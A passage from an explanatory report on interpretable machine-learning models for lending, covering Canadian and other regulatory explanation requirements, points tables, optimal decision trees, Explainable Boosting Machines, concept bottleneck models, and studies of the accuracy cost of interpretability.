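Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) treats explainability as part of managing risk. Under its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, every federally regulated financial institution should rate its models by risk, including any it buys from outside. Each institution should also set its own explainability requirements and have people who did not develop a model review it. The guideline gives customers no right to an explanation.

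OSFI does not define an adequate explanation. Requirements "may vary based on the model's purpose, level of autonomy, regulatory requirements" or potential effect on customers. A Canadian bank could reasonably require much less explanation of a model that picks recipients for marketing emails than of one that refuses loans.

The guideline allows opaque models. OSFI tells institutions to consider the "need for alternative controls, especially for 'black box approaches'", which could mean closer monitoring or limits on how staff use the model. For riskier models, OSFI also mentions "even pursuing a different modeling approach", which could mean choosing an interpretable model, but this is one option among several.

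### Do these laws leave only interpretable models?

None of these rules requires lenders to use interpretable models, despite the common claim that legal requirements for explanations make such models mandatory. The CJEU requires an intelligible account of how a company used someone's data, US law requires accurate main reasons, and OSFI expects controls that match the risk.

The withdrawn CFPB circular best supports the claim. The bureau warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. If no lender could validate such an explanation, the duty to give accurate reasons would effectively ban black-box models.

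But the bureau objected only to models whose decisions a lender cannot explain. According to Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022), it observed that law-abiding companies had long used advanced computational methods and had "been able to provide the rationales for their credit decisions".

How hard it is for a lender to comply with the law using a black-box model depends on the kind of explanation. The lender can check a counterfactual by rerunning the model with changed inputs, so the counterfactual explanation the CJEU suggested suits an opaque model fairly well. Ranking the principal reasons, as US law requires, is harder because the lender has to choose an attribution method and a comparison group, then show that the result is accurate. A later section covers the technical question of whether post-hoc methods are reliable enough for this.

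The law does give lenders an incentive to prefer the points table, because a lender is responsible for a wrong reason even if its explanation software produced it. A lender that uses the trees has to pay for validation and accept some risk of giving a wrong reason, which may be worthwhile if the trees predict defaults much better.

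## How are interpretable models built?

The lender could avoid having to validate post-hoc explanations by building a model whose reasons it can read directly. To do so, it has to restrict the model before training it. Ordinary training looks only for the lowest prediction error. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the interpretable version as a search for the model with the lowest value of

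prediction error + C × complexity

The developer decides what counts as complexity, such as the number of rows in a points table, and sets C, the penalty for each extra unit. When C is zero, training will use any input that reduces the error even slightly. As C rises, an input must reduce the error more to be included. The developer can also set hard constraints, such as requiring every score to be a whole number or requiring that predicted risk never fall as late payments increase.

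### Points tables

The table on which the woman scored 13 points is an example of what researchers call a scoring system. Rudin and colleagues reprint another, which screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Patients get 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40. They lose 6 points for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index below 30 scores 2, so her doctor would send her for a test. Without high blood pressure, she would score −2 and screen negative.

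In a scoring system, complexity is the number of inputs that receive any points. The developer might also require each input's points to be a whole number from −10 to 10. Rounding the decimal weights of an ordinary linear model produces whole numbers but can discard useful information. For example, if the weights are 5.3, 6.1 and many others between 0.05 and 0.31, rounding changes the large weights to 5 and 6 and all the others to zero, although the small ones together may have contributed a good deal to the predictions.

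The alternative is to search for the best whole numbers directly. With 21 possible whole numbers for each input, five inputs allow about 4 million tables and ten allow about 17 trillion. Specialised solvers make the search manageable by ruling out large groups of tables at once. They also let the developer add requirements that are hard to meet by rounding, such as a cap on false alarms. Hospitals use one score built this way, 2HELPS2B, to guide the treatment of critically ill patients.

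A points table adds the same nine points to everyone's score for a late payment. A developer who thinks late payments matter more when card balances are high needs a different design, or an extra row for late payments combined with high balances.

### Small decision trees

A decision tree handles combinations easily, because it can include a question about late payments only on the branch for people with high balances. Its complexity is the number of leaves, the end points where it makes a prediction. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), Babbar, McTavish and colleagues minimise the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.001 and 10,000 records from the lender, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than ten predictions.

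Finding the best small tree is hard because there are so many possible trees. Suppose the lender turns its inputs into 50 yes-no questions, such as "is she using more than half of her card limits?" If every path through the tree has two questions, there are 50 choices for the first question and 49 for each of the two that can follow it, which makes about 120,000 trees. With three questions per path there are about 640 billion, and with four there are about 15 trillion trillion. Researchers proved in the 1970s that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

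Most software therefore builds trees greedily. It picks the question that best separates good loans from bad ones, divides the records, and repeats this within each group without revising earlier choices. This can work badly when two inputs matter only in combination. Suppose the borrowers who default are mostly young people with many credit lines and older people with few. Neither age nor the number of credit lines predicts default well alone, so a greedy procedure may pass over both, although together they would. Rudin and colleagues show a standard test problem on which a greedy method produced a tree with 16 leaves, while an optimal method found a more accurate one with nine.

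Optimal methods use branch and bound. Suppose the program has already found a tree whose error plus penalty is 0.08. If it calculates that no tree opening with a question about age can score below 0.09, it can discard all of those trees without building them. Optimal methods still struggle when there are hundreds of inputs or the trees are deep. Babbar and colleagues found that poor choices do the most harm near the top of the tree, where they affect the most records. Their method, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly near the top and greedily near the leaves. It runs more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with almost no loss in performance.

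Such a search often finds many trees that are almost equally good, which researchers call a Rashomon set. The lender can choose one that doesn't use age, or one that its loan officers find sensible. The reasons an applicant receives therefore depend partly on which tree the lender happens to pick.

Decision trees become harder to read as they grow. A tree with 200 leaves is too big for an auditor to take in, but a person affected by one of its decisions would need to read only the handful of questions on her path. The tree would provide a good local explanation of that decision, but no usable global explanation of the model.

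### One curve for each input

A yes-no question about whether card use exceeds 50 percent separates people at 49 and 51 percent but treats those at 51 and 99 percent alike. A generalised additive model (GAM) draws a curve for each input instead:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability of default, x₁ to xₙ are the applicant's inputs, each f is a curve, and β₀ is a constant. The lender reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights to the constant.

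The link function g is needed because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of contributions can be any number. For a yes-no outcome, the usual choice is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. A 50 percent chance has log-odds of 0, and a 7 percent chance, with odds of 7 to 93, has log-odds of −2.59.

The developer can add terms f(xᵢ, xⱼ), which depend on two inputs together and appear as heat maps. A points table is a simple GAM whose curves are staircases with whole-number steps. In the woman's table, the staircase for card use rises by one point every 10 percent.

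### How an Explainable Boosting Machine learns the curves

The earliest GAMs, from the 1980s, used smooth curves called splines. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced a Microsoft software package with a newer version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It builds each curve out of small decision trees, so the curve can jump where the data change abruptly.

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, set out the training procedure while using it to predict earthquake damage. For the lender it would go like this:

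1. Give every past borrower the same starting score. If 7 percent of them defaulted, it is −2.59.
2. Compare the predictions with what happened, and fit a tiny tree to the errors using one input only, such as card use. With at most three leaves, the tree might separate borrowers using under 30 percent of their limits, those between 30 and 80 percent, and those above 80.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's correction to the scores. Hsiao and colleagues used 1 percent.
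4. Fit another tiny tree to the remaining errors using a different input, and continue until every input has had a turn.
5. Repeat the cycle, for up to 5,000 rounds, and stop early once predictions on held-out records no longer improve.

The lender now has thousands of trees, but each uses a single input, so all the card-use trees add up to one curve for card use. The lender can keep the curve and discard the trees. It couldn't do this with the original 500 boosted trees, because each of those mixes several inputs. The corrections in step 3 also have to be small. If the card-use tree corrected as much error as it could in the first round, the model would attribute to card use any effect that card use shares with inputs later in the cycle.

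The software then fits a small two-input tree to the remaining errors for every possible pair of inputs, keeps the pairs that reduce those errors most, and trains heat maps for them in the same cyclical way. Finally, it shifts each curve and heat map so that its average over the training records is zero, and adds the difference to the constant. Without this step, the same model could have a constant of 5 or 8, with curves at different heights, and people would read it differently.

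The software first sorts each input's values into bins, so the curves are staircases with many small steps, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out. Since February 2024, the package's default settings have also smoothed the curves and departed from strict turn-taking. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, this can improve accuracy but may change the graphs. A lender that retrains on the same data with a newer release could therefore give people different reasons, so it should record which version it used.

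### The woman's application again

Suppose the lender trains an EBM on its past loans and enters the woman's record. The contributions below are hypothetical.

| Term | Her value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.90 |
| Age | 55 | −0.20 |
| Share of card limits in use | 60 percent | +0.50 |
| Open credit lines and loans | 9 | +0.06 |
| Real-estate loans | 1 | −0.08 |
| Earlier late payment | Yes | +0.70 |
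| Card use and late payment together | 60 percent, yes | +0.10 |
| Total | | −1.82 |

The constant is lower than −2.59 because centring makes it the average of all borrowers' scores, which differs from the log-odds of the average risk. To turn the total into a probability, the lender calculates 1/(1 + e^1.82), or 1/7.17, which is 13.9 percent. That is above its 10 percent limit, so it turns her down, as it did with the points table.

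The applicant can see what counted against her, but log-odds are harder to interpret than points. A contribution of +0.70 roughly doubles the odds of default. That would raise a 7 percent risk to 13 percent but a 50 percent risk to 67 percent, so the lender can't truthfully tell every applicant that a late payment adds six percentage points.

Suppose she had used 20 percent of her limits instead of 60. The card-use curve might then contribute −0.10 and the heat map −0.05. Her total would be −2.57 and her risk 7.1 percent, so the lender would approve the loan. The lender has to read two graphs to work out the effect of this one input. It is also unclear how much of her original score came from her card balances, since the +0.10 from the heat map is due equally to the late payment.

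### Too many graphs

This problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. Hsiao and colleagues' model had only five inputs, but it consisted of five curves and ten heat maps, one for each pair of inputs. A lender with fifteen inputs would have 105 pairs to choose from. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and heat maps of EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that nobody can usefully check them against what experts know.

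Koike's solution is to use a few pair terms and limit each to a single smooth hill or valley. One example model predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from three such terms. For one passenger, these terms and the constant add up to about −1.92, which means a 13 percent chance of survival. Nearly all of that score comes from the term that lowers the score of adults in the cheaper classes. A reader can understand the whole model and compare it with what historians know about the evacuation.

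*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes an alternative called CALM, which replaces the heat maps with several curves for the same input. In data on bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour peaks at the morning and evening commutes on working days, and around midday on days off. A plain GAM averages these two patterns into a curve that describes neither kind of day. CALM draws two curves to show the effect of the hour, while the paper's comparison model, an additive model with pairs, needs a curve and seven heat maps. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from CALM's curves than from heat maps.

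In CALM, one feature can change which curve applies to another. If the lender had one card-use curve for people with a late payment and another for everybody else, the late payment would make its own contribution to the woman's score and also change which curve applied to her card balances. Someone who looked only at the late-payment graph would miss the second effect, so CALM's graphs mark the points where such switches happen.

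### Curves that mislead

A lender might still draw the wrong conclusions from a model with only five curves. Hsiao and colleagues trained their EBM on the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways. Engineers know that shallow groundwater makes this more likely, but the model's curve showed the reverse where the groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 of the training sites had water that shallow, and the ground had moved at just two of them, possibly because of soil types that the data did not record.

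The example also shows why interpretable models are useful. Hsiao and colleagues could see the mistake on the graph and correct that part of the curve by hand, with a 4 to 5 percent loss in accuracy. With boosted trees, they might have seen signs of the problem in a post-hoc explanation, but they would have had no curve to edit.

An ordinary EBM graph doesn't show how much a curve depends on a few unusual records. The standard check is to retrain the model many times on resampled data and see how much the curve moves, which takes a lot of computing. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changes the training procedure to calculate an error band for each curve with much less computing. If the band were wide for applicants over 80, the lender would have little reason to rely on the curve's shape there.

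Even with plentiful data, an interpretable model can mislead. Rudin and colleagues describe a medical generalized additive model (GAM) which found that patients with asthma did better than others, probably because doctors knew they were at high risk and gave them better care. The curve accurately showed what the model had learned, and the pattern was present in the records, but it would have been dangerous to conclude that asthma patients needed less care.

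Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose the lender adds total card debt as an input, and in its records this rises and falls almost exactly with the share of limits in use. One model might give the woman +0.50 for the share and nothing for the debt, while another might give her +0.25 for each. Both would put her risk at 13.9 percent, so the lender could not tell from the predictions which was right. Because an EBM learns in small steps, it tends to divide the credit between such inputs. With enough correlated inputs, each contribution could become so small that card balances dropped out of her list of main reasons.

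Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) demonstrated this in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, using artificial data so they knew the correct answer. They generated an outcome from three inputs, then replaced one with a closely related input. The typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, but the new model showed an effect for an input that had no direct effect. Centring the curves doesn't fix this, because it only sets each curve's height. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several models that predict about equally well instead of presenting one as the answer.

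A developer can therefore truthfully say that an additive model's explanation shows how the model calculated a score, but not that it shows what causes people to default, or that another equally good model would have produced the same reasons.

### Named concepts for images

All these designs need inputs that mean something individually, as income and late payments do but the pixels of a medical scan don't.

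A concept bottleneck model gets around this by working in two stages. A neural network takes the image and estimates the probability that each concept on a short, named list is present. A simpler model then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, tried the design on photographs of birds and X-rays of knees. For knees, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is how severe the arthritis is. The second stage can be as simple as a points table. If the network gives bone spurs a high probability but a radiologist sees none, she can correct that estimate and recalculate the result.

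To train the network, the developer normally needs people to label the concepts in many images, which can be expensive. The list of concepts also has to include everything that matters. If severity depends partly on something the list leaves out, the second stage will make avoidable mistakes.

Only the second stage is interpretable. The radiologist still can't follow how the first stage got from pixels to "bone spurs". Rudin and colleagues accept this for images because a person may be able to look at the picture and verify the concept. A radiologist can see a bone spur, but this check works less well for a concept such as "early tissue damage" if experts disagree about what it looks like.

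The concepts can also carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the network gives a 91 percent probability of bone spurs to mild cases of arthritis and 97 percent to severe ones, although the spurs are equally obvious in both. A reader would take both numbers to mean that spurs are present. But the second stage can learn to treat 97 percent as a sign of severe arthritis, so the difference in diagnosis comes from something in the image that isn't one of the listed concepts.

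Leakage is especially likely when the developer trains both stages together, because the network can then improve its results by encoding extra information in the concept scores. Training the network on the concepts alone no longer rewards this, but leakage is still possible because the scores depend on the entire image. To check for it, the developer can round every score to yes or no and retrain the second stage. If accuracy drops sharply, the unrounded scores probably contained information beyond the named concepts, though some of the loss may come from discarding the network's uncertainty about those concepts.

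Rudin and colleagues discuss a stricter requirement that all of a layer's information about a concept pass through a single unit of the network. This stops information about bone spurs from reaching the answer by another route, but it doesn't by itself stop the bone-spur unit from carrying other information.

Other image models compare parts of a picture with examples from training. One such network, ProtoPNet, might identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble those in stored pictures of that species. No one has to name the concepts in advance, but the network may learn useless examples. In mammograms, for instance, it might learn to match a doctor's notes on the image. Someone looking through the stored examples could spot this, but would then have to replace the bad ones without disrupting the rest of the model.

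### Opening up foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a great many tables. TabPFN, a well-known example, learned from millions of artificial datasets, according to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026). The lender would give it the records of past loans and the woman's application, and it would return a probability straight away, with no training on the lender's data. This is convenient, but it leaves the lender with even less to read than boosted trees do. In 2026, researchers tried several ways of making these models easier to follow.

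Miftachov and colleagues replaced the last part of such a network with a weighted average of past outcomes. In the simplest version, the network selects a fixed number of past borrowers who most resemble the applicant. If it selects 50 and seven of them defaulted, it estimates the woman's risk at 14 percent. A loan officer could read the 50 files and judge whether the comparison was fair. But nobody can follow the network's calculation of which borrowers are similar, and privacy would normally prevent the lender from showing the woman the files.

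A method called TICL³ explains predictions in terms of inputs instead. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum first fit one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new applicant, they use the foundation model to find similar past cases and fit a second formula that corrects the first one's errors on those cases. The woman's score is the sum of the two formulas' results, so the contributions of her inputs add up to it exactly, as in an EBM.

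She couldn't learn why she got that particular formula. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how her inputs affected the selection of similar cases or the resulting weights. Her neighbour's late payment might count for more or less than hers, and the lender would have no single table or set of curves to show an auditor. If she reduced her card balances, the network might select different comparison cases, so she couldn't rely on her current formula to predict the new result.

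Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) had run into a similar difficulty in *XNNTAB* with a smaller neural network, trained separately on each dataset. The network predicts by adding up internal patterns, and a separate program describes the patterns with rules such as "unmarried, under 37.5 years old and with less than a certain level of education". On a credit dataset, an average decision involved 19 patterns whose rules had about three conditions each, so a reader would have to read more than 50 conditions. Many rules matched only some of the people who strongly activated the pattern, and some patterns had no rule. The addition is exact, but the rules are post-hoc explanations of the patterns and may not be faithful.

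Using the foundation model only to help build a simpler model is safer. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses one to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should include. CALM can also use a foundation model to find the groups that need separate curves, and then fits the curves to the original data. With either method, the lender would have graphs it could print and check. The foundation model would influence which graphs the lender had, but would not be used to calculate the woman's score.

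## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

Interpretable models usually give up little accuracy on tabular data. In a recent set of 386 tests, an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) was on average about one percentage point less accurate than a leading boosted-tree program. But interpretable models do far worse on a few datasets, so a lender can't tell from the average how much accuracy it would lose on its own loan records. The newest tabular foundation models are more accurate than both EBMs and boosted trees.

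### Why a trade-off seems inevitable

Boosted trees can reproduce any points table, because small trees can add the same points as each row. The models that the lender could build from 500 trees therefore include every points table it might use, along with a vast number of others. The best of these models must fit the training records at least as well as the best points table. In general, limiting the choice of models can't improve the best possible fit to the training data and often makes it worse.

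This reasoning is sound, but only for the training records. The accuracy gap concerns unseen data, where a flexible model can lose whatever it gained by memorising old loans. The reasoning also doesn't establish how large the gap is. It could be a hundredth of a percentage point or ten points.

Many people have treated a large accuracy gap as a fact anyway. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reprints a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA that appears to show accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on data.

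A better reason to expect a gap is that some problems are complicated. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that interpretable models can't adequately represent many interesting real-world problems. For example, if the effect of one gene depends on dozens of others, a model made of a separate curve for each gene will miss most of that effect. The paper also cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. How much accuracy interpretable models give up then depends largely on how often tabular problems are this complicated.

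### Many good models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main argument is that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, so a simple one may be among them.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define this group of near-equals, the Rashomon set, as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

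Here F is the set of all models being considered, L(f) is a model's average error on the training records, f̂ is the model with the lowest L(f), and θ is the extra error the developer will tolerate. If the lender's best model gets 6.0 percent of past loans wrong and the lender tolerates half a percentage point more, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that gets at most 6.5 percent wrong.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why such sets should often be large. Outcomes like loan repayment are noisy. If two borrowers have identical records, but one loses her job and defaults while the other repays, no model could have predicted the difference from their records. Noise makes complex models less reliable on new records, so developers have to use simpler ones, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. If simple models can also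 approximate complex ones closely, some of the good models will be simple.

Rudin's argument concerns problems such as predicting default, illness or crime from records. She doesn't extend it to images and language, where large neural networks have easily outperformed other models. There is much less noise in those problems, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

She also thinks Breiman was too harsh in giving single decision trees a B for prediction. The trees he had in mind came from CART, a 1984 program that builds them greedily. He had no computer that could search for the best small tree, so he couldn't know how well it would predict.

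### Readable models and better data

Rudin's other argument is that a readable model helps its builders correct the data. From 2007 she worked with a team that predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and information about cables from the nineteenth century. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. But power engineers could read and comment on the simpler models, which helped the team correct the data and some false assumptions about it. These corrections significantly improved the predictions.

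Benchmarks train every model on the same fixed data, so they leave out this benefit and may make interpretable models look worse than they would be in practice. But the lender could also use a points table to find mistakes in its records and then train 500 trees on the corrected records. The New York case is therefore a strong reason to build an interpretable model at some stage, but a weaker reason to use that model for the decisions.

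### What the argument leaves unproved

Semenova and colleagues prove that a simple model can do almost as well as a complex one under certain conditions. Take a set of N simple models inside a larger set of complex ones. Assume that at least one simple model has a true error, meaning its error over everyone the model might ever score, within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

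E − √((ln N + ln(2/ε)) / 2n) ≤ e ≤ E + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

where e is the training error of the best simple model, E is the true error of the best complex model, and n is the number of training records. Error here is the share of wrong predictions.

Suppose the lender has 10,000 records and considers the roughly 4 million points tables that use five inputs. With 95 percent confidence, its best table's training error is at most 1.2 percentage points plus γ above the best complex model's true error, and at most 3.1 points below it. These margins are as large as many of the gaps people argue about, so the theorem wouldn't settle a dispute over one percentage point.

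The bigger difficulty is that nobody can check the assumption, because the true error includes applicants the lender has never seen. Semenova and colleagues make it plausible with an example based on random draws. If 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are near the best, 526 models picked at random will almost certainly include one of them. They concede that the example is artificial. Simple models aren't a random sample, and they can all fail in the same way. If default depends on age and the number of credit lines only in combination, every model that treats the two separately will miss the pattern.

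The argument therefore shows that an accurate simple model is likely to exist for many noisy problems, but not that one exists for a particular lender. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods, such as random forests, boosted trees and logistic regression, before searching for a simple model. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search is more likely to succeed.

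### Ninety datasets

In 2022, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou measured the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models on 90 public datasets with yes-no outcomes. Their interpretable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients. They chose seven because psychologists often cite it as the most items people can hold in mind at once. Their black boxes were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines, and any trees, rule lists or regressions with more than 50 elements.

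They trained the models on three-quarters of each dataset and compared F1 scores on the rest. The best black box beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69 percent). Its lead was usually small but very large on a few datasets, and on a few others the interpretable model won by a wide margin.

The gap tended to be larger in datasets where a straight boundary separated the two outcomes poorly, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. This fits Rudin's argument about noise. The evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers looked for patterns among many properties of just 90 datasets.

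The design probably favoured the black boxes a little. The researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test records, and they had more black-box candidates, so one of those was more likely to do well by luck. The limit of seven is also strict enough to exclude a typical credit scoring model, which has more inputs than that. However, the comparison left out boosted trees, which might have widened the gap.

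Some of the researchers also described the results for managers in INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*. The two accounts are hard to reconcile:

| Account | What it reports |
|---|---|
| The study | The best black box was ahead on 68.89 percent of datasets |
| The popular article | An interpretable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70 percent |

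If the black box was ahead on 62 datasets, only 28, or 31 percent, needed no sacrifice of accuracy at all. The article's figure may include datasets with small losses, but the article doesn't mention this. The two figures are so close that the article may have reversed the result. The study's version is the safer one to quote.

The difference matters for PANELFIT's rule that an organisation should choose the understandable algorithm when two perform equally well. The rule would have applied to 31 percent of these datasets if read strictly, and to most of them if a small loss counts as a tie.

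Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou also narrowed the gap slightly by training small models on the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. The lender could do this by labelling each past borrower with the trees' prediction and fitting a points table to those labels. The trees may filter out some of the noise in the real outcomes, which would make the table easier to fit. On average, the method improved the small models where the black box had been ahead, and made no clear difference elsewhere.

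### Newer additive models

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model (GAM) with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. Five of the alternatives were black boxes, including random forests and two boosted-tree programs, and the other two were linear models and decision trees. After 68,500 training runs, the paper concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

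The word "strict" matters because the experiment refutes the view that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but doesn't show that the gap is zero on every dataset. A sample of 20 datasets could easily miss the rare ones with a very large gap.

Hospital data support the same conclusion. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* used GAMs to predict deaths and lengths of stay. The GAMs scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower than black boxes on the area under the curve. For deaths, this measure is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

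*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets. The model ranked 7th of 32 on both yes-no outcomes and outcomes with more than two categories, and 11th of 29 on numerical outcomes. These are good results for a model that the researchers didn't tune separately for each dataset. But it has a term for every pair of inputs, so it isn't easy to follow even though it is additive.

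Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how well models predict new cases that differ from the training data. They cut a region out of each dataset, trained on the rest and tested on the missing part. For the lender, this would be like training on everyone except middle-aged borrowers with moderate card balances and then scoring those people. The researchers chose regions that would be hard to predict.

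On 18 of 22 datasets, performance fell less for their additive model than for LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. The additive model's drop in R² was 0.25 smaller on average, but two datasets account for much of that figure, and the median difference was 0.12.

A gap measured on old records may therefore shrink when a lender starts serving a new group of customers. The experiment is weaker evidence about a recession, because it kept the relationship between inputs and outcomes the same. In a recession that relationship may change too.

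### COMPAS

American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules is equally accurate. The short model predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

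Neither model is very accurate. For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid showed short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online, most of whom had little or no expertise in criminal justice. On average, the participants correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Since mostly untrained people came this close to a commercial tool, the main limit on accuracy is probably how little can be predicted from the records.

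COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy, though it is often cited as proof that it doesn't. Its owner keeps the formula secret, so outsiders don't know how complex it is. A three-rule list that matches its accuracy shows that courts could have an open model without losing accuracy, but not that the best possible black box would do no better. Rudin offers stronger evidence, reporting that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate at predicting re-offending across many definitions and types of crime.

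A long list of inputs can also reduce accuracy in practice. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with only 3 percent of forms with three entries (age, sex and earlier offences). A benchmark run on clean data wouldn't show this difference.

### Evidence from FICO

Evidence from Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO scores, is closer to the lender's problem. Rudin describes a 2001 exchange between Breiman and Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit models there. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test records. A large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network, which had 2,000 connection weights and was built on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

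Fair Isaac later held a public contest on explainable models, using about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. Entrants had 23 inputs to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe an entry that won a FICO Recognition Award. Their model sorts the inputs into groups, calculates a small score for each group and combines these scores into a final risk. They also forced the risk to rise or fall with certain inputs, as lenders expect. They concluded that a carefully designed model of this kind may be no less accurate than more complex ones.

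This supports Hoadley, but the award isn't a measure of accuracy, because it was for a whole package that included an interactive display and several kinds of explanation. The applicants had also already been screened as at risk of default, by a rule that the contest data didn't disclose, so the results might differ for a lender that assesses everyone who applies.

One of the model's inputs, "External Risk Estimate", appears from its name to be a score calculated elsewhere. An applicant with a value of 33 receives 1.799 points for it, and anyone can check the sum that produces those points. But she would also need to know where the 33 came from. If simple models do well partly because inputs like this already combine many facts about the borrower, some of the complexity is hidden in how those inputs are calculated.

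### Does the lost accuracy buy understanding?

Most of these studies assume that small trees and additive models are interpretable and measure only how well the models predict. Bell and colleagues tested that assumption in two public policy settings. They asked people to predict a model's output or identify its most important input, and also asked how well they felt they understood the model.

They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also did not find that people understood interpretable models better than black boxes. One reason they suggest is that more information about a model may confuse people.

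This weakens the case for giving up accuracy solely to help users understand a model. But an auditor can use a points table to recompute the woman's 13 points and confirm that the letter gives the real reasons, even if most applicants would find the table confusing. Bell and colleagues' tests of understanding don't measure that benefit.

### Training time

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of interpretable models, covering 16 methods on 216 datasets. Its results show how much accuracy a developer can lose by choosing the wrong interpretable model, but not how large the accuracy gap is between interpretable and black-box models, because it included no black boxes.

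For numerical outcomes, EBMs did best, closely followed by a method that searches for a short formula, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. For yes-no outcomes such as default, EBMs did slightly better than the rest, which performed similarly except for naive Bayes, a simple method that did badly. Properties of a dataset, such as its size, didn't reliably predict which method would do best on these outcomes, so the lender would have to try several.

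Billa and colleagues also found that interpretable models can take longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax." A program that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as one that builds trees greedily, but its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. The slowest method for predicting yes-no outcomes was an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks.

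This extra computing time matters little to a lender that retrains once a year. Billa and colleagues limited the search for good settings to 6,000 seconds and the final training to 300 seconds on a single processor core, so both steps together take less than two hours for each split of the data. The extra time matters more to a company that retrains every hour or has millions of records. Faster programs such as SPLIT may remove much of it.

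### Have tabular foundation models widened the gap?

They have, at least on small datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues compared their method TICL³ with an EBM, the boosted-tree program CatBoost and the tabular foundation model TabICLv2. They used four collections of datasets with yes-no or multiple-category outcomes. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
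|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
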